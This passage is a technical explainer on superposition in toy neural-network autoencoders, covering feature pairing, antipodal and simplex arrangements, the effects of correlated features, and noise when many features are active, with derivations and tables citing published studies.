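Partners do matter when features differ in how often they are active. With importances of 1, a pair adds p_i p_j/3. Suppose four features have activation probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.04 and 0.02 and must fit into two dimensions:

| Pairs | Sum of p_i p_j | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 with 0.02, and 0.1 with 0.04 | 0.0080 | 0.0027 |
| 0.2 with 0.04, and 0.1 with 0.02 | 0.0100 | 0.0033 |
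| 0.2 with 0.1, and 0.04 with 0.02 | 0.0208 | 0.0069 |

The best arrangement pairs the most frequent feature with the rarest. This holds for any four probabilities a > b > c > d, because ad + bc is smaller than ac + bd by (a − b)(c − d) and smaller than ab + cd by (a − c)(b − d). With more features, we can apply the same comparison to any two pairs, so the second most frequent feature goes with the second rarest, and so on.

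Importance now affects the choice of partner too. If two features are equally frequent but one is more important, the more important one should have the rarer partner, because errors in its output add more to the loss.

Little evidence supports this prediction. Ivanov and colleagues trained a model with 1,024 features, 256 dimensions and sparsities from 0.1 to 0.9. They report that capacity is again proportional to squared length within a group of features, but they don't report which features share a group.

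Training may also fail to find the best matching. Four features in a plane have no positive overlaps only if they form two antipodal pairs at right angles. For the pairs to change, two neighbouring directions have to pass through each other, or one feature has to shrink to zero and grow back elsewhere. In the example, removing even the rarest feature temporarily adds about 0.0064 to the loss. The better matching would reduce the loss by at most 0.0043, but any such temporary increase can stop gradient descent, however large the eventual reduction. The pairs that form early in training may therefore remain.

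### Pairs, triangles and tetrahedra

Instead of pairing features, a model can spread the overlap over more of them. In d dimensions, it can store d + 1 features as vectors of equal length, with the same angle between any two. These vectors form a regular simplex, which is an antipodal pair for d = 1, a triangle for d = 2 and a tetrahedron for d = 3.

All overlaps in a simplex of unit vectors are −1/d, so with zero biases the model makes no error when a single feature is active. When two are active, the earlier formula c²/3 − c³/6, with c = 1/d, gives the mean squared error of each output. Adding this up over all pairs gives the loss for rare features:

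p² × [1/3 + (d − 1)/(6d²)]

| Simplex | Loss divided by p² |
|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | 0.333 |
| Triangle | 0.375 |
| Tetrahedron | 0.370 |
| Ten dimensions, 11 features | 0.348 |

The pair has the lowest loss, and the triangle has the highest. This agrees with the earlier comparison for three equal features in two dimensions, which gave 3p²/8 for a triangle and p²/3 for a pair plus a separate feature.

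This calculation assumes unit lengths, zero biases and small p. Including inputs on which all three features are active raises the triangle's loss to 3p²/8 + p³/8, while the pair's loss of p²/3 is exact. Adjusting the lengths lowers the triangle's loss by about 0.12p³ and the pair's by about 0.01p³. Neither correction changes which arrangement has the lower loss when p is small.

Dense data is different because the best directions are shorter and the best biases are positive. If all three features are active on every input, a triangle with squared lengths of 2/3 and biases of 1/2 has a loss of 0.0831. A pair with squared lengths of 1/2 and the same biases, plus a separate feature, has a loss of 0.0833, the same as the loss from dropping a feature. The triangle does slightly better because the ReLU occasionally corrects one of its outputs but never corrects one of the pair's.

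Even where the pair is better, training can stop at a triangle. If we widen one angle of the triangle while keeping the other two equal to each other, the loss divided by p² rises from 0.3750 to 0.3751 at about 125°, then falls to 0.333 at 180°. At this order in p, the triangle is therefore an extremely shallow local minimum.

### Shapes in a larger model

Elhage and colleagues trained ReLU models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions at a range of sparsities to see which arrangements appear when there are many features. They divided the number of dimensions by the sum of the features' squared lengths. This gives approximately the number of dimensions per stored feature, because stored features have a squared length of roughly 1 and dropped ones have a squared length of roughly 0.

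The number of dimensions per feature falls as the data gets sparser, but not steadily. It stays close to 1 over one range of sparsities and close to 1/2 over another. At 1/2, the features form antipodal pairs, meaning that two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions.

The curve stays at 1/2 partly because m dimensions can hold at most 2m nonzero directions if no two of them have a positive overlap. To prove this, we pick one direction u and subtract from every other direction its component along u. None of the others has a positive overlap with u, so the remainders can't have positive overlaps with each other either. At most one remainder is zero, which happens when a direction points exactly opposite to u. The rest lie in m − 1 dimensions, so by the same argument there are at most 2(m − 1) of them. Adding u and its opposite gives at most 2m.

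If there are exactly 2m directions, each must have an opposite. All other directions must be at right angles to both directions in that pair, because a negative overlap with one would mean a positive overlap with the other. The only such arrangement is therefore m antipodal pairs at right angles to each other.

A model can therefore represent up to 2m features without making errors on inputs with one active feature. With more than 2m, some overlaps are positive, and the model makes errors even on these inputs. On very sparse data this can still be better than dropping a feature, as in the pentagon, but the first feature beyond 2m adds much more interference than the earlier ones did.

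The average hides further structure. Elhage and colleagues also plotted the dimensionality of each feature, which is their name for capacity, and found that the values cluster at a few fractions. Each fraction is the number of dimensions a shape occupies divided by the number of features in it:

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality | Largest overlap, unit lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
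| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | −0.33 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | −0.5 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 0.31 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | about 0.3 |

A square antiprism consists of two parallel squares, one turned 45° relative to the other. It stores more features per dimension than the pentagon, and its largest overlap is about the same. Dropped features form a cluster at 0.

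The tetrahedra and triangles are consistent with the calculation that favours pairs. With 400 features available, a model stores fewer than two per dimension only on fairly dense data, where the approximation for small p no longer holds. The differences in loss between these shapes are also so small that training may not settle on the best one.

### Why the groups are separate

All these shapes have at most three dimensions, although the hidden space has 30. Elhage and colleagues explain this with tegum products, which combine shapes by placing them in subspaces at right angles to each other. They describe a triangular bipyramid, which has five corners in three dimensions, as a triangle combined with an antipodal pair. In the models, three of its features have a dimensionality of 2/3 and two have 1/2, whereas all five would have 3/5 if they shared the space equally. A pentagonal bipyramid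 similarly has five features at 2/5 and two at 1/2, and an octahedron combines three antipodal pairs.

Features in different groups can't interfere, however many are active. To see how much this helps, consider 60 features in 30 dimensions with p = 0.05. If their directions have unit length and cover the space evenly, each feature's squared overlaps with the other features add up to 1, however the directions are arranged. In antipodal pairs, this total comes from a single partner. If it were spread evenly over the 59 other features, each overlap would have a size of about 0.13.

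The paired and spread-out arrangements have the same loss in the linear model but very different losses with a ReLU. When one feature in a pair is active, there is a 5% chance that its partner is too. In the spread-out arrangement, there is a 95% chance that at least one interfering feature is active, and an average of three features are active per input, so their leaks add up.

The spread-out arrangement also has positive overlaps. If about half of the total squared overlap is positive, inputs with only one active feature already add roughly 10p to the loss at zero bias, whereas the 30 pairs have a total loss of 10p². At p = 0.05, that is about 0.5 for the spread-out arrangement and 0.025 for the pairs. Negative biases would narrow this gap but would distort the active features.

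The extra loss from several leaks at once explains the small groups better than using the full capacity does. Using the full capacity forces features into groups at right angles that each cover their own subspace evenly. But one group of all the features, spread evenly over all 30 dimensions, also satisfies this theorem. Although Ivanov and colleagues present the theorem as a complete description of the shapes in the toy model, it only limits which shapes are possible.

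The groups may be less clean in some models. Ivanov and colleagues found that some features spread across several groups at high sparsity. In a comment published with the original paper, Tom Henighan and Chris Olah report that the shapes often become cleaner with longer training and when more features have to fit in the same dimensions, especially on very sparse data.

One of Bal's models seems to contradict this. It had 160 equally important features, 20 dimensions and 99% sparsity. Every feature had a squared length of about 1.40 and a dimensionality of about 0.08, and overlapped slightly with very many others. Bal calls this diffuse sharing and treats it as a separate kind of arrangement.

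The low dimensionality is partly due to Bal's formula, which does not rescale W_i to length one. With the usual definition, the value is about 0.11 (0.08 × 1.40), close to the 0.125 that each feature would have if all 160 shared the 20 dimensions equally. The model therefore uses most of its capacity, but apparently without small groups. The missing rescaling also explains an impossible result in the same experiments, where all 80 features in a 20-dimensional model appear to have their own dimension on dense data.

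Elhage and colleagues suspect that the neat shapes are partly peculiar to the toy model. Shi and colleagues add that the shapes depend on the training objective and the data. Guo and colleagues associate them with models that have few dimensions and few active features.

### A pentagon with one unusual feature

Features in real data are unlikely to be equally frequent. Elhage and colleagues varied the frequency of one feature in the pentagon experiment described earlier, with a baseline of p = 0.05. As they made the feature rarer, the other four directions moved towards it, until it dropped out at about 2.5 times rarer than the rest. When they made it more frequent, the other directions moved away.

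The one-active loss explains these movements. At zero bias, a positive overlap of size c between features i and j adds (p_i + p_j)c²/3, so the push between neighbours is proportional to p_i + p_j. Doubling one feature's frequency makes the push between it and its neighbours 1.5 times as strong, while dividing that frequency by 2.5 reduces the push to 70%.

The push never falls below half its original strength, however rare the feature becomes, because the neighbours still leak into the rare feature's output. But the loss from dropping the feature falls in proportion to its frequency, so a feature that is rare enough is no longer worth storing.

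If only inputs with one active feature counted, this point would come later. In the sparse limit, the pentagon's total loss is 0.24, where 1 is the loss from dropping a feature of normal frequency. The model should therefore keep the unusual feature until it is more than four times rarer than the others. But at p = 0.05, when a feature in the original pentagon is active, at least one other feature is also active about 19% of the time. With unit lengths and zero biases, inputs with two active features add about 2.2p² to the loss of a regular pentagon and only 0.67p² to that of two antipodal pairs. This difference is probably why the pairs replace the pentagon earlier.

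### Where training stops

All these comparisons concern the lowest loss, which training often doesn't reach, as in the pentagon experiment. Elhage and colleagues found it much harder to reach the best arrangement with two hidden dimensions than with three. This is probably because directions can move around each other in three dimensions but not in a plane.

When models change shape, they tend to do so suddenly. Elhage and colleagues tracked one model whose many equal features all ended up in antipodal pairs. During training, the dimensionalities of some features jumped between values and swapped places. The loss dropped at the same moments, very slightly at the first jump and more at a later one.

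Chen and colleagues started 30 runs of their six-feature model near a square, and only about a quarter moved from one known arrangement to another within 4,500 passes through the training data. Finding a shape in a trained model is therefore weak evidence that the shape is optimal, unless many runs from different starting points end in the same shape.

Stopping training too early can even produce superposition when the model has enough dimensions for every feature. Bal trained models with 20 features and 20 dimensions. After 1,500 steps, about 8% of the features still shared dimensions at a sparsity of 0.95, and about 82% did at 0.99. After 8,000 steps, none did. Rare features appear in few training batches, so their directions take longer to separate.

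## What changes when features occur together?

So far, we have calculated the losses as if features were active independently. In real text, "January" and "February" often appear in the same passage, while many other pairs of words almost never do. This dependence changes both the linear formula and the loss from sharing a dimension in the ReLU model.

### The covariance terms

For correlated features, the mixed products in the derivation for the linear model no longer average to zero. The average of (x_i − μ_i)(x_j − μ_j) is the covariance of the two features, Cov(x_i, x_j), and the average squared error on feature i becomes

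v_i (1 − ||W_i||²)² + Σ_{j≠i} v_j (W_i·W_j)²
− 2(1 − ||W_i||²) Σ_{j≠i} (W_i·W_j) Cov(x_i, x_j)
+ Σ_{j≠k} (W_i·W_j)(W_i·W_k) Cov(x_j, x_k)

where j and k in the last sum both differ from i. The best bias is the same as before, since it depends only on the means.

The top line is the old formula. The middle line lowers the loss when feature i's direction is shorter than one and overlaps positively with the directions of features that tend to be active at the same time. The output for feature i then contains only part of its own signal, and leaks from the other features make up for some of the rest. At length one no signal is missing, so the leaks can't help. Negative overlap with negatively correlated features lowers the loss in the same way.

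The last line covers two interfering features that leak into the same output. If the two features are positively correlated, leaks of the same sign reinforce each other, while leaks of opposite sign partly cancel. Suppose feature i has length one and overlaps of 0.5 and −0.5 with two features of variance v. Their leaks add 0.5v to feature i's error if the two are uncorrelated, but only 0.5v(1 − ρ) if they have a positive correlation ρ.

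### Two correlated features in one dimension

Take two features with importance 1, variance v and positive correlation ρ. Dropping one and storing the other at full length gives a loss of v, whatever the correlation. Storing both along the same direction, W = [1/√2, 1/√2], makes each output the average of the two features. The feature-benefit term is then v/2, the interference term is another v/2, and the covariance terms subtract ρv:

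L = v(1 − ρ)

If two features share the same direction and length, the loss at ρ = 0 equals the loss from dropping one of them, as we saw for independent features. At ρ = 0.75 it is a quarter of that. If the correlation is negative, opposite directions of the same length give a loss of v(1 − |ρ|).

No linear arrangement does better. The principal components of the data are the sum of the two features divided by √2, which has variance v(1 + ρ), and their difference divided by √2, which has variance v(1 − ρ). One dimension can hold only one of these, so the best linear model stores the sum and loses the difference. With more features of equal importance, it stores the m components with the largest variance, which may not match single features.

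### Joint activity in the ReLU model

Correlation is the wrong measure for the ReLU model, because an antipodal pair makes errors only when both features are active. In its loss, we replace p_i p_j by P_ij, the probability that features i and j are active together:

P_ij (I_i + I_j)/6

This assumes that the values of the two features are still independent once both are active. Mutually exclusive features have P_ij = 0, so an antipodal pair stores them without loss.

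For two features with importance 1 and activation probability p, let t be the chance that one is active given that the other is. Both are then active with probability P_ij = pt. The antipodal pair has a loss of pt/3, and the merged direction [1/√2, 1/√2] has a loss of p/3 − pt/4. The table shows these losses at p = 0.05, where dropping a feature and predicting its mean adds 0.0160 whatever the value of t.

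| Chance t that the partner is active | Correlation | Antipodal pair | Merged direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (mutually exclusive) | −0.04 | 0 | 0.0167 |
| 0.05 (independent) | 0 | 0.0008 | 0.0160 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.0083 | 0.0104 |
| 1 (always together) | 0.74 | 0.0167 | 0.0042 |

The two losses cross at t = 4/7. This generalizes the threshold from the phase diagram of two equal features, since t = p when features are independent. The antipodal pair is better below t = 4/7, even for features with a clear positive correlation, and merging is better above it.

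The top two rows show why the correlation coefficient can be misleading. Rare features that never occur together have a correlation close to zero, so their mutual exclusion barely reduces a linear model's loss, but it removes the whole loss of the antipodal pair in the ReLU model.

### Correlated and exclusive features in trained models

Elhage and colleagues tested the effect of dependence between features with two kinds of synthetic data. In a correlated set, one random draw decides whether all the features are active or all are zero, but the values of active features are still independent. In an anti-correlated set, at most one feature is active at a time.

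With two correlated sets of two features and two dimensions, the trained models placed the features of each set at right angles, which gives a lower loss. Four features in a plane can form two antipodal pairs. The total loss is 2p²/3 if each pair combines features from different sets and 2p/3 if each pair combines features from the same set, which is 20 times as much at p = 0.05. With anti-correlated sets, the models instead placed the features of each set in opposite directions, where they cannot interfere.

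The same pattern appeared in a model with ten dimensions and two sets of ten correlated features. The model had more features than dimensions, but the feature directions within each set were almost at right angles. Elhage and colleagues call this a local almost-orthogonal basis. They suggest that if it also occurs in real networks, researchers could use principal component analysis on inputs where only one set is active.

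Training can pass through the linear solution before reaching its final arrangement. In a three-dimensional model with two correlated sets of three features, the feature directions first formed a solution like that of principal component analysis, then moved apart. They ended as an octahedron in which opposite corners belong to different sets. Other runs took different routes but often ended in the same arrangement.

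When right angles aren't available, correlated features end up close together. Elhage and colleagues trained models with three correlated pairs in two dimensions. On very sparse data, the six directions formed a hexagon with the two members of each pair side by side. As the features became more frequent, the pairs merged one after another:

| Activation probability | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.05 | Hexagon, no pair merged |
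| About 0.05 to 0.15 | One pair merged |
| About 0.15 to 0.2 | Two pairs merged |
| About 0.25 to 0.5 | All three pairs merged |
| Above about 0.5 | Closest to principal component analysis |

Once two features are merged, both get the same output, so they can no longer be told apart. Elhage and colleagues conclude that principal component analysis and superposition trade off against each other, with correlation between features favouring principal component analysis and sparsity favouring superposition.

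We can check the two ends of this sequence with zero biases. When one pair is active, a regular hexagon with squared lengths of 2/3 has an average loss of 1/18, compared with 1/12 for three merged pairs at 120°. When two pairs are active, the loss is about 0.47 for the hexagon and 0.43 for the merged pairs. Merging therefore becomes better once several pairs are often active together. A rise in correlation doesn't cause this change, because the correlation within a pair in this data is 3(1 − p)/(4 − 3p), which falls from 0.75 for very rare features to 0.6 at p = 0.5.

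This hexagon also differs from the one Chen and colleagues found for inputs with a single active feature. Theirs has long directions and negative biases, which suppress the leaks between neighbours. Here the directions have length less than one, because the leak from a partner supplies part of the missing signal.

### Correlations from real text

Synthetic pairs lack most of the structure of real data, where one word can be related to hundreds of others. Prieto and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of autoencoder on bags of words, lists that record which words a passage contains but not their order. Their vocabulary was 10,000 frequent words from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding common function words. Each input covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and has a 1 for every word that appears in them. As in the toy data, the features are known, but their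 correlations come from real text.

Prieto and colleagues call interference constructive when it moves an output towards the correct value. If the inputs vary along no more than m directions, a linear model with m dimensions can reconstruct them exactly, and the total leak into output i (after centring) is

(1 − ||W_i||²) x_i

The leaks supply exactly the part of the signal that the short feature direction leaves out. This is approximate for real data, because text also has many weaker directions of variation.

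They generated 12 binary features to see when a ReLU model uses such a solution. The features are arranged in a circle, like the months of the year, and neighbours are often active together. The principal components of such data are sine and cosine waves around the circle, so the linear model with two dimensions also places the features in a circle. By symmetry, each feature's direction has a squared length of 2/12, so a feature supplies a sixth of its own output and its neighbours supply the rest.

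The ReLU model also formed this circular structure when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions it formed antipodal pairs, and with 12 it gave each feature its own dimension. Six is the smallest number of dimensions in which 12 directions can avoid all positive overlap, so the model switched to antipodal pairs as soon as they could hold every feature. For data arranged in a figure of eight or on a sphere, the linear and ReLU models were likewise similar in two or three dimensions but differed in higher dimensions.

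Real month names also formed a circle in a ReLU model with 1,000 dimensions. No two months were at right angles, yet a linear decoder trained on the hidden vectors explained 98% of the variance of the month features. Seasonal words lay near the months they occur with. When "December" and "Christmas" were both present, the leak from "December" improved the output for "Christmas". But when all the months were present, their leaks into "Christmas" almost cancelled out.

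Two studies of word embeddings, vectors built by counting which words occur near each other, suggest that the circle has more than one source. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* obtains a circle using only the counts of months near other months. This first required dealing with "may", which was about six times as frequent as the other months because it is usually a verb.

In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026), keeping only the uses of "may" that look like dates raised the similarity between predicted and actual month vectors from 0.90 to 0.96.

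*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) also shows that the circle can remain when every co-occurrence between two months is removed, as long as the data includes strongly seasonal words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite, so these words indicate the time of year on their own. The overlap between two months therefore needn't come from their direct covariance.

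### Help from context and errors from context

The model's output for some words depends almost entirely on context. When "Beatles" was the only active word, the model of Prieto and colleagues returned almost nothing for it. On real passages, the model explained more than half of the word's variance, and the other words improved its output in 81% of the passages containing "Beatles". When related words appear in a passage that doesn't mention the band, the negative bias and the ReLU keep the output for "Beatles" near zero. Interference from other words therefore helps the same feature in some passages and has to be suppressed in others.

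When a model's output for a feature depends on which other features are present, that output is partly a guess. Prieto and colleagues found that words clustered by meaning even when the model explained less than 30% of their variance. A cluster of medical words in a trained model therefore shows that the model has captured what those words have in common, but not that it can tell them apart.

### Narrow bottlenecks and weight decay

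The clusters were distinct in a model with 200 dimensions and weaker in one with 800. They reappeared with 800 dimensions when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training.

They explain this by the total squared length of the feature directions. For a linear projection onto m dimensions, the total is exactly m. For a model that stores each feature at about length one and relies on the ReLU to remove leaks, it is close to the number of stored features, which can be many times larger. Weight decay therefore favours the projection. Storing m features and dropping the rest also gives a total of m, but the projection can reconstruct more than m features reasonably well because the features are correlated.

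The two-feature example shows the size of the effect. The merged direction has a total squared length of 1 and the antipodal pair has 2. If weight decay adds λ times this total to the loss and the lengths stay fixed, merging becomes better at

t = 4/7 − 12λ/(7p)

instead of at 4/7. With p = 0.05 and λ = 0.005, the threshold falls from 0.57 to 0.40. The shift is larger for rarer features, because their reconstruction errors add less to the loss while the penalty on their weights stays the same.

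### Is the standard account incomplete?

Prieto and colleagues argue that the usual picture of superposition, in which the model minimizes interference and filters it out as noise, is incomplete for realistic data. Their criticism applies to the two-term formula, which has no covariance terms, and to any account based only on independent features.

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues had already found that positive interference between correlated features is preferable to negative interference, and that pairs of correlated features can merge into their principal component. They also wrote that a comprehensive theory of unequal and correlated features was still far off. Prieto and colleagues acknowledge these experiments in a footnote, but point out that the merged features became indistinguishable. In their own data, many features share a few strong components in different proportions. For example,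 each month has its own place on a circle, so the model can use the overlap and still tell the months apart. Their new contributions are this result, the evidence from real text, and the effect of weight decay.

Some of the disagreement is about the definition of superposition. Elhage and colleagues contrast superposition with principal component analysis (PCA), whereas Prieto and colleagues count PCA as a form of superposition if the features overlap and a decoder can recover them accurately enough. They call it linear superposition when a linear decoder is sufficient. Shi and colleagues adopt this definition in their survey and explicitly state the class of decoders and the permitted error. Whether features count as recovered depends on that error. For example, merging two features with a correlation of 0.75 explains 87.5% of each one's variance, which counts as recovery at a tolerance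 of 15% but not at 10%.

The ReLU's filtering also remains important in the bag-of-words models. In one with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues found that a linear decoder could recover at least half of the variance for the 522 most frequent words. Another 4,073 words reached that level only with a nonlinear decoder. Constructive interference may still help many of these, as it does for "Beatles", but it doesn't replace the ReLU. Prieto and colleagues say they have no complete mathematical account of when each mechanism dominates.

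### Arrangements that repeat across training runs

When features are independent, equally important and equally frequent, swapping two of them doesn't change the loss, so which ones share a dimension depends on chance. Correlations between features make the pairing less random. To measure this effect, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers from different random starting points in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*.

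Each input contains evidence for several classes, and the classifier must pick the class with the most evidence after compressing the input into a few dimensions. Inputs were independent in one version of the data and active in pairs in another. In a third, the classes formed a circle and neighbours were often active together. For each version and size, Stevinson and colleagues trained ten models, calculated the cosines between all class directions in each, and correlated these cosines between models. A correlation of 1 means two models have the same arrangement of class directions, up to rotation or reflection.

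| Classes, dimensions | Independent | Paired | Circular |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 2 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 30, 10 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| 90, 30 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

Pairing constrains the angle within each pair but not how the pairs are arranged relative to one another, which is probably why it has less effect in larger models. The circular correlations involve every class and largely determine the whole arrangement.

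These models are classifiers with a different loss and no ReLU, so they don't test the two terms directly. They do bear on whether researchers can detect polysemantic neurons by comparing separately trained models, a question Elhage and colleagues raised. The comparison could work if these neurons grouped features at random, but shared correlations make it unreliable because different models may group the same features.

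Image classifiers gave a similar result, except when they were pretrained. Stevinson and colleagues trained models from scratch on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, and the class directions were similar across runs. When they instead started from a network trained on millions of other images, accuracy was close to 100% and the order of the classes varied at random. They suggest that the arrangement reflects which classes a network confuses, and that an almost perfect classifier has no such confusions to influence it.

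### Incidental and structural interference

Ivanov and colleagues distinguish two reasons for features to share dimensions. Interference is incidental when unrelated features, such as marine biology and abstract algebra, share a dimension because they rarely occur together. It is structural when the shared space reflects a real relationship, such as the order of the days of the week. Someone trying to interpret a network would want to undo incidental sharing but preserve structural sharing.

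The illustration has five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, while heads and tails form an antipodal pair perpendicular to it. But heads and tails also fit the description of incidental interference, since a coin never shows both. The loss favours an antipodal pair for any two mutually exclusive features, related or not. Triangles also appear in toy models whose features are independent, so we can't tell from the shape alone why features share a space.

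The circle of months follows the pattern of which months occur together, which suggests that correlations cause it. Prieto and colleagues contrast this with a network trained to add numbers modulo 113, whose number vectors also form circles. Each pair of numbers occurs only once in that data, so correlations can't explain these circles. The network instead uses sines and cosines of the numbers to compute the sum. Accuracy was still 94% when Prieto and colleagues kept only the directions that carry these values, and it fell to 3% when they removed those directions.

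## Does the balance still hold with thousands of features and many active at once?

With n = 10,000 independent features, each active with probability p = 0.005, an average input has 50 active features, which form 1,225 pairs. Inputs with a single active feature almost never occur, so the one-active loss describes almost none of the data. Listing the pairs doesn't help either, but each output receives dozens of small leaks, and their sum follows simple statistical laws.

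### Many small leaks add up to noise

If 10,000 directions of length one are spread evenly over 1,000 dimensions, two of them typically overlap by about 0.03, with either sign, so a feature active at 0.5 leaks about 0.015 into another output. Fifty such leaks partly cancel, and their sum typically has a size of about 0.12. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many small independent contributions is close to a normal (Gaussian) distribution, so its mean and variance describe it almost completely. The bias can cancel the mean, which leaves the variance.

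For directions of length one, the variance of the leaks into output i is Σ_{j≠i} v (W_i·W_j)². This is the linear model's interference term for that output, with importance 1. Welch's bound on the total overlap therefore limits how small the noise can be. Averaged over the features, its variance satisfies

σ² ≥ v(n/m − 1)

The average number of active features is E = np. If features are rare and m is much smaller than n, the right-hand side is close to E/(3m), so noise grows with the number of active features and falls with the number of dimensions.

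Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024), in *The Persian Rug*, prove this bound for a model whose decoder has its own weights. The noise is minimal only if the product of decoder and encoder is a symmetric matrix, so reusing W in the decoder doesn't increase the noise.

They also checked whether the noise in trained models is Gaussian. For each output, they divided the sum of the cubed sizes of the overlaps by the 3/2 power of the sum of their squares. This ratio is 1 when a single overlap dominates, as in an antipodal pair, and 1/√N when N overlaps have the same size. The largest ratio in each model fell towards zero as the number of features grew to 8,192. However, only a fraction p of the overlapping features is active at a time, so the noise is close to Gaussian only if Np is also large.

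### Active and inactive outputs

In the large models that Cowsik and colleagues trained, all features look alike. One model with 512 features and p = 0.045 multiplied every feature by about 1.29 and had biases of about −0.18, and both values varied by only 0.01. The polygons for a single active feature also had long directions and negative biases, which suppressed leaks between neighbours.

If all features have the same multiplier a and bias b, every output is ReLU(a(x + ν) + b), where x is the feature's value and ν is the noise. The loss per feature then splits according to whether the feature is active:

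L = (1 − p) L_off + p L_on

L_off is the average squared output when the feature is inactive and the output should be zero. L_on is the average squared error when the feature is active.

On inputs with one active feature, this split is the same as before, with interference in L_off and the feature's own reconstruction error in L_on. With many active features, noise also disturbs the active outputs, so L_on contains both kinds of error. L_on and L_off still add up to the total loss, because every feature is either active or inactive on a given input, but they no longer separate the errors by cause.

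When the noise is small, the loss can again be separated into feature benefit and interference. Most active outputs stay above zero, where the ReLU leaves them unchanged, and the product of signal and noise averages to zero, as in the linear model. The ambiguity with two active features therefore almost disappears in a large model with enough dimensions.

To see how much each cause contributes, set the bias to −βσ, which is β standard deviations of the noise. Lengthening the directions compensates for part of this subtraction, but the best length still leaves an error of β²σ²/4 in each active output. The loss per feature becomes approximately

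σ² [ F(β) + p(1 + β²/4) ]

F(β) is the mean square of standard Gaussian noise after subtracting β and setting negative values to zero. It falls very quickly as β grows. At p = 0.005, the best β is about 2.4, where F(β) is 0.0018, so the bias and the ReLU remove more than 99.8% of the noise power from inactive outputs. The noise left in inactive outputs makes up 13% of the loss, noise in active outputs makes up 36%, and distortion from the bias and the longer directions makes up the remaining 51%. As in the polygons, the model has turned much of the interference into distortion of its signals.

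The bracket adds up to 0.014 at this p. Interference would add the full σ² to the loss for every output in a linear model with unit directions, but it adds only about 1.4% of that in the ReLU model.

A better activation function could not improve much on the ReLU. TopK and JumpReLU tolerate positive overlap on very sparse inputs, but with Gaussian noise even a decoder given the set of active features has to estimate each value from x + ν, and the noise has destroyed part of the information. Cowsik and colleagues prove that any function that acts on each output separately, or only selects outputs, has an error of at least order pσ². By the formula above, the ReLU's loss at p = 0.005 is about 2.8 times this minimum.

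### A matrix without training

If only a, b and σ matter, then any matrix with the right values should perform as well as a trained one. Cowsik and colleagues built such a matrix from a Hadamard matrix, a square array of +1s and −1s whose rows are perpendicular. They picked m of its n rows at random. Each column of the selection, divided by √m, is a feature direction of length one, and these directions reach the lower bound on the noise exactly. After they tuned the two remaining numbers, a and b, the resulting n-by-n matrix had essentially the same loss as trained models across a range of widths.

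This is good evidence that the fine structure of the weights hardly matters in these models, but the random selection isn't the best possible arrangement. If m = n/2 and we choose the bottom half of the rows of a standard Hadamard matrix instead of a random half, every column has an exact opposite, so the features form antipodal pairs. The total overlap is the same, but the noise is no longer Gaussian and the loss is lower, as in the earlier comparison of paired and spread-out features. At p = 0.005, even with 50 of the 10,000 features active at once, the pairs have a loss of about 0.000004 per feature, less than a fifth of the 0.000023 for Gaussian noise of the same variance. This difference would be invisible on a plot that also shows the loss of a linear model.

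Guo and colleagues found that training uses this to some extent. They measured the overlaps in models with 10,000 features whose directions all had to have the same length. The variance of the noise was at its lower bound, so training could reduce the loss only by changing the shape of the distribution. Training made large positive noise values rarer than in a Gaussian and made negative ones, which the ReLU removes from inactive outputs, more common. The asymmetry depends roughly on m/n and vanishes as that ratio goes to zero. The preference for negative overlap therefore persists in large models, but it has little effect when there are very many features per dimension.

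### Dropping or representing a feature

The calculation so far assumes that the model stores every feature. Guo and colleagues work out when this is worthwhile in large models. Their active features take values from 0 to 2. The formulas here use 0 to 1, which divides every loss by four but doesn't change which features are worth storing.

A dropped feature adds about p/3 to the loss, regardless of the number of dimensions m. The loss from a represented feature depends on the noise, which comes only from other represented features. If the model represents r of the n features and r is much larger than m, the noise variance is about rp/(3m).

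The best bias follows from the formula above. Inactive outputs are about 1/p times as common as active ones, so the model has to push the noise in them down until F(β) is comparable to p. Because F falls roughly as e^(−β²/2), this requires β² ≈ 2 log(1/p), with the natural logarithm. For very rare features the distortion term then dominates, and a represented feature adds about

(rp²/6m) log(1/p)

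Multiplying by r and adding the dropped features gives the total loss:

(r²p²/6m) log(1/p) + (n − r)p/3

The first term contains r² because every additional feature adds noise to all the others. Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives the best number of represented features:

r = m / (p log(1/p))

This number reaches n at the critical width

m* = np log(1/p) = E log(n/E)

With n = 10,000 and E = 50, log(n/E) is 5.3 and m* is about 265. The model should therefore be able to represent all 10,000 features with roughly five dimensions for each active one. At this width, a represented feature's own loss is half that of a dropped one. But representing the last feature also disturbs the outputs of the other 9,999, which doubles its added loss and makes it equal to the loss from dropping the feature. Leaving out this interference with other features would put the threshold at half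 the width.

| Dimensions m | Features represented | Loss per feature |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,890 | 0.0015 |
| 100 | 3,770 | 0.0014 |
| 265 | 10,000 | 0.0008 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.0002 |

These values come from the formulas, which assume small noise and are therefore rough near the critical width. The noise there has a standard deviation of about 0.25, half the size of an average active value. In the trained models of Guo and colleagues, full representation began at a width of 350. Their own prediction computes the Gaussian averages numerically instead of assuming small noise, and it closely matches the trained models.

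The expression E log(n/E) also appears in compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. There it gives the number of random measurements needed to recover a signal with E nonzero entries out of n. Compressed sensing guarantees exact recovery by solving an optimization problem for each input, whereas Cowsik and colleagues stress that one linear map followed by a ReLU always leaves an error.

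### Partial and full representation

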